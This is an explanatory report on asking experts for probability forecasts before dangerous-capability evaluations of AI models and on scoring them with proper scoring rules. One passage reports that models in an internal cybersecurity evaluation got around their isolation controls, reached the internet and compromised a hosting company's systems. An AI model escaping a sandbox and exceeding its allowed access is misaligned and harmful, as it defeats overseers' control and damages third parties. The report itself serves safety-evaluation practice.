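# Eliciting expert forecasts before dangerous-capability evaluations with incentive-compatible protocols

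## What experts are asked before a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or making a biological weapon. Before running the test, evaluators can ask experts to predict the results. A pre-evaluation forecast is a prediction stated in probabilities that the expert cannot change once testing starts. An elicitation protocol is the set of rules for asking for, recording, scoring and rewarding these forecasts. The protocol is incentive-compatible if an expert expects to do best by reporting what they truly believe.

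The theory behind these protocols developed through work on weather forecasts, prediction markets and surveys, and its use in AI evaluations is more recent. No published protocol appears to combine all the parts such an evaluation would need. Some of the parts are supported by proofs and a few have been tried on AI tests, but combining them still requires reasoning beyond those results.

### Evaluations and thresholds

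Developers test their own models, and governments have begun to test them too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agency has agreements with five developers, who supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

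In the simplest evaluations, a model works through a set of tasks alone and evaluators count its successes. Other evaluations measure uplift, which is how much access to the model improves people's performance at a task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people with only their usual tools. If 10% of participants finish a task without the model and 30% finish it with the model, the uplift is 3. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, and then have to argue that success at the proxy predicts success at the real task.

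A model's success on a task is stronger evidence about its abilities than a failure, because a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a benchmark of software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% over several. An expert who forecasts the model's score without knowing the scaffolding therefore has to guess both what the scaffolding will be and how well the model will perform with it.

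A threshold is a result, fixed in advance, that triggers a safety measure or further testing. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its safety policy, describes the logic as "if-then", meaning that the company brings in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The evaluation nonprofit METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that most of them compare evaluation results with stated capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

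On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the higher threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it concluded that the model does meet the threshold, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. Expert judgement therefore already informs these decisions, but OpenAI's August announcement did not describe how it had questioned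 the experts or what odds they gave, both of which a protocol would record.

Most thresholds in company policies describe an ability, so someone has to judge whether a set of test scores demonstrates it. Anthropic reports a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not enough to show that the risk is high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company adds that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind addressed part of the problem by adding a numerical trigger ahead of the qualitative one. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, since superseded, it planned "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" to flag when a critical level may be near.

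The answer to a forecasting question can depend on what counts as a finding. Suppose someone had asked experts on August 1 whether OpenAI would find Astra to be at the Critical level by the end of the month. The answer is yes if "find" includes "cannot rule out", but no if it requires a positive conclusion, which OpenAI reached one day after the deadline.

### A test with 40 tasks

A made-up evaluation with a clean threshold makes the mechanics easier to follow. A model attempts 40 multi-step tasks, each of which it either solves or does not. If it solves 20 or more, the developer must tighten security and order further tests. Before the run, an expert gives these probabilities:

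- 0.35 to 0–9 tasks solved
- 0.35 to 10–19
- 0.20 to 20–29
- 0.10 to 30–40

The four ranges cover every possible count and do not overlap, so their probabilities sum to 1. The expert assigns a total probability of 0.30 to reaching the threshold, because the last two ranges lie at or above it.

The number of tasks solved is the main result and the easiest to ask about, because everyone can list the possible results beforehand and nobody will dispute which one occurred. Experts can also forecast intermediate observations, such as whether the model gets through the first stage of a given task, how many of the first ten tasks it solves, or whether its errors come from poor planning or misused tools. This works only if someone defines these observations beforehand and records them during the evaluation.

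A third kind of question, such as "What main reason for failure will the evaluators report?", has no ready list of answers. An expert might suggest that the model loses track of long plans, refuses the task, or runs out of its allotted time. The true answer may be one that none of the experts thought of. In July 2026, models in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that isolated them, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of possible observations drawn up before that test could easily have omitted this. Yet open questions are often the most relevant to safety, since a model that fails because it runs out of time is much closer to success than one that cannot understand the task.

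### The order of events

Forecasts are only worth scoring if the steps happen in the right order. The organisers first fix the questions and the rules for deciding the answers. For the 40-task test, this means settling which version of the model the evaluators will use, what scaffolding and how many attempts per task it will get, what counts as solved, and who decides doubtful cases. The experts then submit their probabilities, and the organisers lock them with a time stamp. The evaluators run the test only after the forecasts are locked. They record intermediate observations as they arise, because a log reconstructed afterwards will be biased towards the final result. They then declare the result, and the organisers score the forecasts against it.

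The nearest published procedure is the "prediction evaluation" in Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. In Chan's example, a developer submits its own test results to a regulator when it applies for permission to release a model. The regulator builds a new, wider set of tests and describes them to the developer in detail, but keeps the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. A developer that scores close to 50%, no better than chance, has shown that it does not understand how its own results carry over to new situations, and the regulator may ask for more testing or block the release.

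The monitored environment is meant to stop forecasters from secretly running the test beforehand, which is the simplest way to predict its result. This is a risk whenever the forecasters work for the developer, and locking the forecasts doesn't prevent it. A weakness of Chan's version is that it asks for yes-or-no answers. An expert who gives the model a 0.30 chance of completing a task and one who gives it a 0.01 chance must both answer "no", although the second is much more confident in that answer.

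Locked forecasts also need to be stored somewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that government AI safety institutes host secure preregistration for uplift studies. Researchers would deposit their plans in an access-controlled repository, and independent reviewers would examine the methods before data collection begins. The proposal concerns study plans, but adding forecasts to the deposit would be a small step and would keep sensitive details of the test out of public view.

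### What a forecast made beforehand is for

The simplest use of a forecast is to show whether a result is surprising. In the example, the expert gave a probability of 0.10 to the range that includes 33 solved tasks and 0.35 to the range that includes 12, so a score of 33 would be more surprising. Without the forecast, nobody could tell from the score alone whether to be concerned. Chan suggests that a developer whose model is unexpectedly capable in some setting may want to investigate further and check that its safeguards are sufficient.

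A locked forecast also guards against hindsight bias. Once people know that the model solved 22 tasks, many will sincerely remember having thought this likely, whether or not they did. Others can check those memories against the recorded forecasts.

Eliciting forecasts can also bring out assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should explicitly state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations whenever they use the results to argue that a model is safe. Such arguments rely heavily on two assumptions: that a model which does not show a capability under test is unlikely to cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker, precursor abilities before the dangerous ones arrive. Both are hard to dispute or check when stated so generally, but forecast questions can make them specific. For example, if the model solves fewer than 20 tasks, how likely is it that another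 team, with better scaffolding and three more months, gets the same model past 20? An expert who answers 0.4 does not believe that a low score is reassuring, and the developer should know this before relying on one.

Finally, experts can say how each result would change their view of the risk. The expert in the example could also estimate, for each range, the probability that the model would give serious help to real attackers.

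| Tasks solved | Probability of this result | Probability of serious help to attackers, given this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 10–19 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 20–29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30–40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives about 0.11, which must match the expert's estimate of the risk before the test if the numbers are consistent. Reaching the threshold would raise that estimate to 0.30, and falling short would lower it to about 0.035, so the test is informative for this expert. Another expert might put 0.11 in every row, perhaps because they believe the tasks have little to do with real attacks. It is better to learn that before anyone pays for the evaluation, while there is still time to change the tasks.

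Chan acknowledges that it is unclear whether eliciting forecasts is worth the effort. There may be hardly anyone who can predict evaluation results well, in which case repeating the exercise for every model would teach little. Some evidence on this exists, including experts' forecasts of a wet-lab trial. A developer that doubts its evaluation results could also skip the forecasts and run more tests, but this is less practical when tests are slow. A forecast takes days, while large studies with human participants can take months, and Anthropic notes that more powerful models are available by the time these studies finish.

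### Why an expert might not report what they believe

None of these uses survives if the experts write down something other than their beliefs, and they have several reasons to do so.

Concern for reputation affects forecasts in different ways. An expert who has spent years warning of rapid progress will find it awkward to give a probability of only 0.30 that the threshold will be reached. A junior researcher may move towards the number senior colleagues seem to hold, because being wrong is less risky when others are wrong too. Someone who wants attention may instead make an extreme forecast, hoping people will remember the one that proved right.

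Caution can lead experts to overstate the probability that a model will reach the threshold. If the model reaches it after an expert called this unlikely, the error looks grave, while a false alarm is soon forgotten. An expert who believes the probability is 0.30 may therefore report 0.60. Chan points out that a regulator could make this worse by punishing underestimates more heavily, since underestimating a model is likely to do more damage than overestimating it. Developers would then have a strong incentive to overestimate. Chan suggests judging the reasoning as well as the number, or penalising forecasters who repeatedly overestimate. A cleaner approach is to build the caution into the threshold, so that decision-makers who fear missing a danger can act at 15 solved tasks instead of 20. If the experts have already inflated their probabilities out of caution, the decision-makers will unknowingly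 adjust for the same concern twice.

Employers also have a financial interest in the result, which can be large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three consequences of the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident: a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, a continuing hold on its largest planned run of that kind, and new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. An employee who expects such consequences has a reason to forecast low, at least where a low forecast might lead to lighter testing, while a competitor or a campaigner for stricter rules may have a reason to forecast high.

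A forecast can be biased but honest. In *Forecasting research results*, Vivalt describes earlier work with Aidan Coville of the World Bank in which policymakers had systematically higher expectations of social programmes than researchers did. The policymakers may well have believed their forecasts. If so, rewarding honesty would only have made the forecasts reflect their optimism more accurately.

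Experts may also put in too little effort. Reading 40 task descriptions and thinking about how the model might fail at each takes many hours, whereas copying the previous model's score and adding a little takes a minute. An expert who does this may still be sincere. A protocol therefore has to reward both honesty and effort, and a rule that rewards the first may not reward the second. Meteorologists began working on the honesty problem in the 1950s, as Witkowski et al. recount in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). They developed proper scoring rules, formulas under which forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting anything but their true probabilities.

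## Scoring forecasts when the possible results are listed

The obvious way to score a forecast, by the probability the expert gave to what actually happened, can reward experts for claiming certainty they do not have. In the 40-task test, the expert believes the model has a 0.30 chance of reaching the threshold. If they report 0.30, they score 0.30 if the model reaches the threshold and 0.70 if it falls short, so they expect to score 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58. If they report 0, they score 0 if the model reaches the threshold and 1 if it falls short, so they expect to score 0.70.

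This expert's expected score for reporting x is 0.70 − 0.40x, which is highest when x is 0. Experts maximise their expected score by reporting 0 if their belief is below one half and 1 if it is above. The organisers would learn no more than from the yes-or-no predictions in Chan's procedure.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same effect in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. For each forecast, they took five runs of a weather model, drew a bell curve around the average, and looked for the width that scored best. Typical errors were about 1.55 times the spread of the runs, so a sensible curve would be somewhat wider than that spread. Under four strictly proper rules, the best widths were between 1.62 and 2.41 times the spread. They also tried a score equal to the height of the curve at the observed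 pressure, which is the continuous version of paying the stated probability. Under that score, the best width was 0.05 times the spread, which gives a nearly certain forecast that would usually have been wrong.

### The logarithmic and quadratic rules

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting their own probabilities gives an expert a higher expected score, calculated with those probabilities, than any other report would. Experts who care only about their expected score therefore do best by reporting honestly, but those who dislike risk may still report probabilities that differ from their beliefs.

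Under the logarithmic rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurred. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 and a probability of 0.1 scores −2.30. Glenn Brier published the quadratic rule in 1950, looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. This rule compares the stated probability of each possible result with the truth, which is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the others. The score is the sum of the squared differences, with a minus sign in front. Many authors leave out the minus sign, so a low "Brier score" is a good one.

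Both proofs are short when there are only two possible results. Let p be the expert's true probability that the model reaches the threshold and x the probability they report. Under the logarithmic rule the expected score is

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

The slope of the expected score with respect to x is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which equals (p − x) / (x(1 − x)). This is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above p, so the expected score is highest at x = p.

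Under the quadratic rule, the expert scores −2(1 − x)² if the model reaches the threshold and −2x² if it does not. The expected score is −2p(1 − x)² − 2(1 − p)x², and multiplying out gives

−2p(1 − p) − 2(x − p)².

The expert cannot change the first term. The second is zero when x = p and negative otherwise, so honestly reporting x = p is again the expert's single best choice.

For the expert who believes 0.30, the expected scores are as follows.

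| Reported probability | Score equal to stated probability | Logarithmic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −∞ | −0.600 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 | −0.765 | −0.500 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.611 | −0.420 |
| 0.35 | 0.56 | −0.616 | −0.425 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.795 | −0.600 |

An expert who believes the probability is 0.30 now expects a worse score if they report 0.60 out of caution or 0.10 to play down the danger.

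Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, start from the requirement of honesty and derive the two rules. If f(x) is the score for giving probability x to what happened, honesty requires that p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p). Choosing f′(p) = 1/p makes both sides equal 1 and gives the logarithmic rule. Choosing f′(p) = 1 − p makes both sides equal p(1 − p) and gives the quadratic rule, apart from its scale. There are infinitely many other solutions. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, points out that one can pick almost any increasing function for probabilities up to one half and let the condition determine the rest. For example, a rule is strictly proper if it scores x, the flawed payment, when x is at most 0.5 and ln x − x + 1 + ln 2 when x is higher.

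### Proper rules as convex curves

The mathematician Leonard Savage gave a single description of all these rules in 1971, building on a result that the computer scientist John McCarthy published in 1956. The idea is easiest to see on a graph with the expert's true belief p along the bottom and the expected score up the side.

A report of 0.10 earns one score if the model reaches the threshold and another if it does not, so its expected score is a straight line in the expert's belief p. Every other report has its own straight line, and the expert chooses the report whose line is highest at p. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it bends upwards. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for a report of 0.10 meets this edge at p = 0.10 and lies below it everywhere else, so it is the tangent at that point.

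The construction also works in reverse. Draw any curve G that bends upwards throughout. When an expert reports x, draw the tangent at x and read off its height at the two ends of the graph:

- G(x) + (1 − x)G′(x) is the score if the model reaches the threshold
- G(x) − xG′(x) is the score if it does not

The resulting rule is strictly proper, and G(p) is the expected score of an honest expert with belief p. For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.30 the curve has height −0.611 and slope −0.847, and its tangent runs from −0.357 at p = 0 to −1.204 at p = 1, which are the logarithmic scores ln 0.70 and ln 0.30. With more than two results, tangent planes replace tangent lines. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of the theorem, which shows that every strictly proper rule arises in this way under mild technical conditions.

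The graph also shows why paying the stated probability fails. An honest expert then expects p² + (1 − p)², which is convex, but the payments x and 1 − x do not lie on the curve's tangents. Replacing them with the heights of the tangents gives 1 − 2(1 − x)² and 1 − 2x², which is the quadratic rule plus 1.

A curve with straight stretches gives a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. One example is a rule that pays the expert a fixed sum for giving the highest probability to the result that occurs. Its curve is a V, and all reports on the same arm of the V earn an expert the same expected payment. An expert who believes the probability is 0.30 can therefore report 0.01 without lowering the expected payment.

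The vertical gap between the curve and a tangent is what an expert expects to lose by misreporting. At a belief of 0.30, the logarithmic curve is at −0.611 and the tangent for a report of 0.10 is at −0.765, a gap of 0.154. Near the point of contact, the gap is tiny and grows with the square of the misreport. Someone who believes 0.30 and reports 0.31 expects to lose 0.00024 under the logarithmic rule and 0.00020 under the quadratic rule. Strict properness makes honest reporting the best strategy, but it gives this expert almost no incentive to report the second decimal place accurately.

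The gap grows faster where the curve bends more sharply. The quadratic curve bends equally everywhere, while the bend of the logarithmic curve is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times as great at 0.01 as at 0.50. If a developer would tighten security as soon as the chance of a dangerous result exceeded 0.10, organisers could choose a curve that bends most around 0.10, so that the score rewards precision most near that threshold.

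### Which parts of a report affect the score

If the model solves 22 tasks, two experts who both gave 0.20 to the range 20–29 can still receive different scores, depending on the rule. Suppose the first is the expert from the example, who spread the rest over the other three ranges as 0.35, 0.35 and 0.10, and the second put all of the remaining 0.80 on 0–9. Under the logarithmic rule they both score ln 0.20, or −1.61, because only the probability given to the correct range counts. The quadratic rule also takes into account how they divided the remaining 0.80, so the first expert scores −0.895 and the second scores worse, at −1.28, for putting it all on one wrong range.

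When there are three or more possible results, the logarithmic rule is the only smooth strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability given to what happened, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Waghmare and Ziegel prove this for continuous quantities, and the argument for a list is simple. Let f(p) be the score for giving probability p to the true result. Honesty can earn the best expected score only if p f′(p) is the same for every result, since otherwise the expert could gain by moving a little probability from one result to another. The probabilities of any two results can vary separately as long as a third makes up the difference, so p f′(p) must be constant and f must be a logarithm. With only two results, each probability fixes the other, which is why the quadratic score for a yes-or-no question can also be written in terms of the true result's probability alone.

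Statisticians disagree about whether this property is desirable. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that the value of a scientist's conclusions depends only on the probability they give to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that give credit for near misses. Bernardo's position is reasonable for an unordered list, such as possible reasons why a model failed. If the model ran out of time, it hardly matters how an expert divided the remaining probability between refusals and poor planning. His position is harder to defend for the number of tasks solved, where some wrong answers are much closer than others.

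### The price of a confident error

The two rules differ most when an expert gives a very low probability to something that then happens. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.01 that a model will reach the threshold, and another gives 0.001. If the model reaches it, their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, while their quadratic scores are nearly the same, at −1.960 and −1.996. If it doesn't, the second expert scores only 0.009 higher than the first under the logarithmic rule. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, written for users of the forecasting platform, explains this small gain with the equivalent example of 99% and 99.9%. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Developers often need to do this when deciding how much protection a model needs.

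Under the logarithmic score, an expert who reports a probability of 0 for an outcome that then occurs scores minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. It also rescales the score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The best possible score is then 99.9 and the worst is −897. But with these limits, someone who believes the probability is 0.01% does best by reporting 0.1%, and the organisers cannot distinguish them from someone who believes it is 0.1%.

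Honest experts can also be wrong, and the choice of rule affects which of them scores better. Suppose that models reach a certain kind of threshold in 5% of tests, and that one forecaster always says 0.001 while another always says 0.20. Over many tests, the alarmed forecaster does better under the logarithmic rule, averaging −0.292 against the complacent forecaster's −0.346. The complacent forecaster does better under the quadratic rule, averaging −0.100 against −0.140. More data will not settle the disagreement, because strictly proper rules all rank the true probability first but can rank other forecasts differently. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, note that there is much less research on choosing between proper rules than on characterising them. For dangerous capabilities, the logarithmic rule with limits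 on extreme reports seems the better default, because in this example it gives the lower score to the forecaster whose advice would leave a developer unprepared.

### Pass rates and uplift estimates

Dividing the 40-task test into four ranges treats 20 solved tasks the same as 29. The logarithmic and quadratic rules also ignore the order of the ranges. For example, two experts might both assign a probability of 0.20 to 20–29 solved tasks and 0.10 to 30–40. The first assigns 0.60 to 10–19 and 0.10 to 0–9, and the second does the reverse. If the model solves 22 tasks, the two experts receive identical scores under either rule, although the first expert's forecast was much nearer the result.

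The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, corrects this by turning the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the model will solve at most 0 tasks, at most 1, at most 2, and so on. The penalty is the sum, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the expert's probability and the answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. (For a quantity that can take any value, an integral replaces the sum.) Each question is scored with a version of the quadratic rule, and because adding strictly proper scores together gives another strictly proper score, experts still do best on average by reporting what they believe. If only the three boundaries between the ranges are used, the expert who favoured 10–19 has a penalty of 0.51 and the one who favoured 0–9 has 0.86.

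With a question for every possible count, the penalty is measured in tasks. If an expert is certain that the model will solve 22 tasks and it solves 25, the penalty is 3. This lets organisers compare an expert who gives a full set of probabilities with one who gives a single number, for whom the CRPS is the size of the error.

Some experts will not want to supply 41 probabilities. Organisers can instead ask for a quantile, where they fix a probability and the expert supplies the number. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the value that the expert thinks the result has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Kiefer (2016) shows in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* that organisers cannot simply apply a probability rule here. If they scored the expert on the claim "there is a 90% chance that the model solves at most r tasks", the expert would set r to 40, because the model is certain to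 solve at most 40 tasks.

The quantile rule avoids this with a lopsided penalty. For a quantile at level α, the penalty is α for each unit by which the result exceeds the expert's number and 1 − α for each unit by which it falls below. At the 90% level, an expert who said 29 receives a penalty of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if the result is 33, and 0.1 × 17 = 1.7 if it is 12. Raising the reported number r slightly reduces the penalty by α per unit if the result lies above r and increases it by 1 − α per unit if it lies below. These effects balance on average when the chance of a result below r is exactly α, so experts minimise their expected penalty by reporting their true quantile. At the 50% level the rule is half the absolute error, so it elicits the median. Squared error elicits the mean, which is why "your best estimate" is a poor question unless the expert knows the scoring rule. No proper rule elicits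 the variance by itself, as Hu and Kash point out, so organisers who want to know how uncertain an expert is should ask for two or more quantiles.

Quantiles are particularly convenient for forecasting uplift, because an uplift ratio has no upper limit and is often hard to estimate precisely. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A forecaster of such a study could give 5% and 95% quantiles for the published estimate, forming a 90% interval. Gneiting and Raftery derive an interval score from the quantile rule. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval. If the result is 4.16, an interval from 1.5 to 5 has a penalty of 3.5, and one from 1 to 10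 has a penalty of 9. An interval from 1 to 4 has a width of only 3, but it misses the result by 0.16, so its penalty is 6.2.

Experts cannot beat this rule by making their intervals narrow on average. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery compared 95% intervals taken from the true probabilities with intervals designed to be as narrow as possible. Both contained the result about 95% of the time. The narrow intervals had an average width of 3.79, compared with 4.00, but a higher average penalty, 10.64 compared with 9.55, because they shrank to a single point exactly when the result was most uncertain.

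The CRPS also works for uplift, but it gives the step from 1 to 2 the same weight as the step from 9 to 10. Scoring the logarithm of the uplift makes every doubling count equally, and an expert's quantiles express the same judgements on either scale. Organisers need a plan for a control group in which nobody succeeds, since the ratio is then undefined. They could ask about the two groups' success rates instead. If the main concern is uplift above 10, they should ask for its probability as a separate question. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two forecasts can differ greatly on extreme values and still have almost the same expected score.

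The logarithmic rule also has a version for continuous quantities, in which the expert draws a curve over the possible values and receives the logarithm of its height at the result. This version is a poor choice for a pass rate. With 40 tasks the rate can only be a multiple of 2.5%, so an expert who draws tall, thin spikes at those values can score as highly as they like. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005. Organisers should instead score the number of tasks passed, using either the CRPS or the ordinary logarithmic rule with the 41 possible results from 0 to 40 listed.

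### Setting the size of the payments

If the organisers multiply a strictly proper score by a positive number and add a constant, experts still do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. The organisers can therefore choose the largest and smallest payments first and fit the rule to them. Suppose they have $10,000 for 20 experts and ask each for the probability that the model will reach the threshold. Each payment should be between $0 and $500. Quadratic scores for such a question run from −2 to 0, so the payment is $500 plus 250 times the score. The logarithmic rule can fit a budget only if the organisers limit the reports. If experts must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, a payment of about $501 plus 109 times the score covers the same range.

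Within the same budget, the two rules attach different prices to the same misreport.

| True belief | Report | Expected loss, logarithmic | Expected loss, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.31 | $0.03 | $0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | $20.00 | $45.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | $15.72 | $4.05 |

The quadratic rule better deters exaggeration in the middle of the range. But an expert who reports a 1-in-10 danger as 1-in-100 expects to lose nearly four times as much under the logarithmic rule as under the quadratic. For an expert who believes 0.30, misreporting by 0.01 costs only a few cents under either rule. The logarithmic rule is stricter near zero, where an expert who believes 0.02 and reports 0.01 expects to lose about $0.43. Doubling the budget would double these losses, but the smallest would still be too small to notice.

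Much of the money also goes to experts regardless of what they know. Under the quadratic scheme, an expert who reports 0.50 without reading the task descriptions receives $375 whatever the result, while an expert who honestly reports a belief of 0.30 expects $395. To compare rules fairly, Neyman sets the score for an uninformed report of 0.50 to zero, then adjusts the scale so that a perfectly informed expert has the same average score under each rule. Organisers could do something similar by subtracting $375 from every payment and multiplying what remains. Some experts would then owe money after a bad forecast, and few would agree to that. In practice, ensuring that experts never owe money limits how strong the incentive can be for a given budget.

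The multiplier and the constant have to be fixed before the test. Dividing experts' scores by those of a simple reference forecast, such as one based on the previous model's results, gives them more credit for doing well on hard questions but can reward misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery explain that such "skill scores", which meteorologists use, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, because the divisor depends on the results. The advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a single evaluation may supply only a handful. Subtracting the reference score is harmless, since the expert's report cannot change it. A prize for the best score also spoils a proper rule, because experts then care about finishing first and not about their average score.

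## Whether payment makes experts honest and careful

Strictly proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only if experts want the highest expected payment and can work out which report earns it. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a slightly lower average payment if it were safer. Risk aversion gives even an expert who fully understands the rule a reason to misreport.

### Shading a forecast to play safe

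Under the quadratic payment with a maximum of $500, the options of the expert in the 40-task test, who believes 0.30, include the following.

| Reported probability | Payment if the model reaches the threshold | Payment if it falls short | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $255 | $455 | $395 |
| 0.35 | $289 | $439 | $394 |
| 0.50 | $375 | $375 | $375 |

Moving from 0.30 to 0.35 costs the expert $1.25 on average and adds $34 to the smaller of the two payments. Suppose that the value they place on money grows with its square root, so that $400 is worth only twice as much to them as $100. The value they expect from reporting x is then proportional to

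0.30 √(1 − (1 − x)²) + 0.70 √(1 − x²),

which is highest when x is about 0.35.

The distortion is proportionally larger near zero. With the same attitude to money, an expert who thinks the model has a 0.05 probability of reaching the threshold does best by reporting about 0.105, and one who thinks the probability is 0.01 does best by reporting about 0.036. A developer who took the 0.036 at face value would think the model nearly four times as likely to reach the threshold as the expert does. An expert who is 95% sure that the model will reach it does best by reporting about 0.895.

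These experts judge the payment separately from their wealth. If the first expert instead added it to savings of $50,000 and valued the total in the same way, their best report would be within 0.001 of their belief. Risk aversion should therefore matter little when payments are small compared with an expert's wealth and the expert considers the two together.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, deals with risk aversion by offering a single fixed prize and making the chance of winning it depend on the forecast. An expert who reports x wins with probability 1 − (1 − x)² if the model reaches the threshold and 1 − x² if it does not. These formulas match the quadratic payments, but with chances of winning instead of dollars. An expert who believes the probability is 0.30 and reports it has a 51% chance of the prize if the model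 reaches the threshold and a 91% chance if it does not, or 79% overall.

The expert gets either the prize or nothing, so they should prefer a larger chance of the prize however they feel about risk, and an honest report gives the largest chance. Organisers can run the rule without showing experts a formula. They draw two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the expert wins if the model reaches the threshold and their reported probability is above the smaller number, or if the model falls short and their reported probability is below the larger number.

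Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. Researchers usually can't check a reported belief against the real one, so the experiment gave participants a belief to report. Undergraduates in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability that the computer would pick the red one, for example 3 in 10. They then stated how likely it was that the computer had picked the red urn, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number. Each participant did this ten times, for a prize of $8. Each time, they also gave two more estimates after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn.

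The experimenters told all participants that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in how much else they learned about the rule.

| What participants learned about the rule | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined the chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |
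| A description in words, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of participants who saw the incentives were truthful all ten times, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy was best. The average false report was off by 0.167, so these were not slips of the mouse. Most of the extra errors were towards 0.5. When the true probability was not 0.5, participants who saw the incentives moved towards it in 28.3% of their reports, compared with 5.8% for those who did not.

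Participants in another group were not told the chances at the start, but after each round they saw what their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, so people learned to misreport as they came to understand the rule.

Risk aversion does not seem to explain the misreporting, since participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. A likelier explanation is that hedging barely lowers the overall chance of winning. Someone who knows that the probability is 0.80 and reports 0.70 lowers that chance from 84% to 83%, but raises their chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurs from 36% to 51%. One participant wrote that they stuck to 50–50 because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of winning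 chances without a forecasting task, and most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance.

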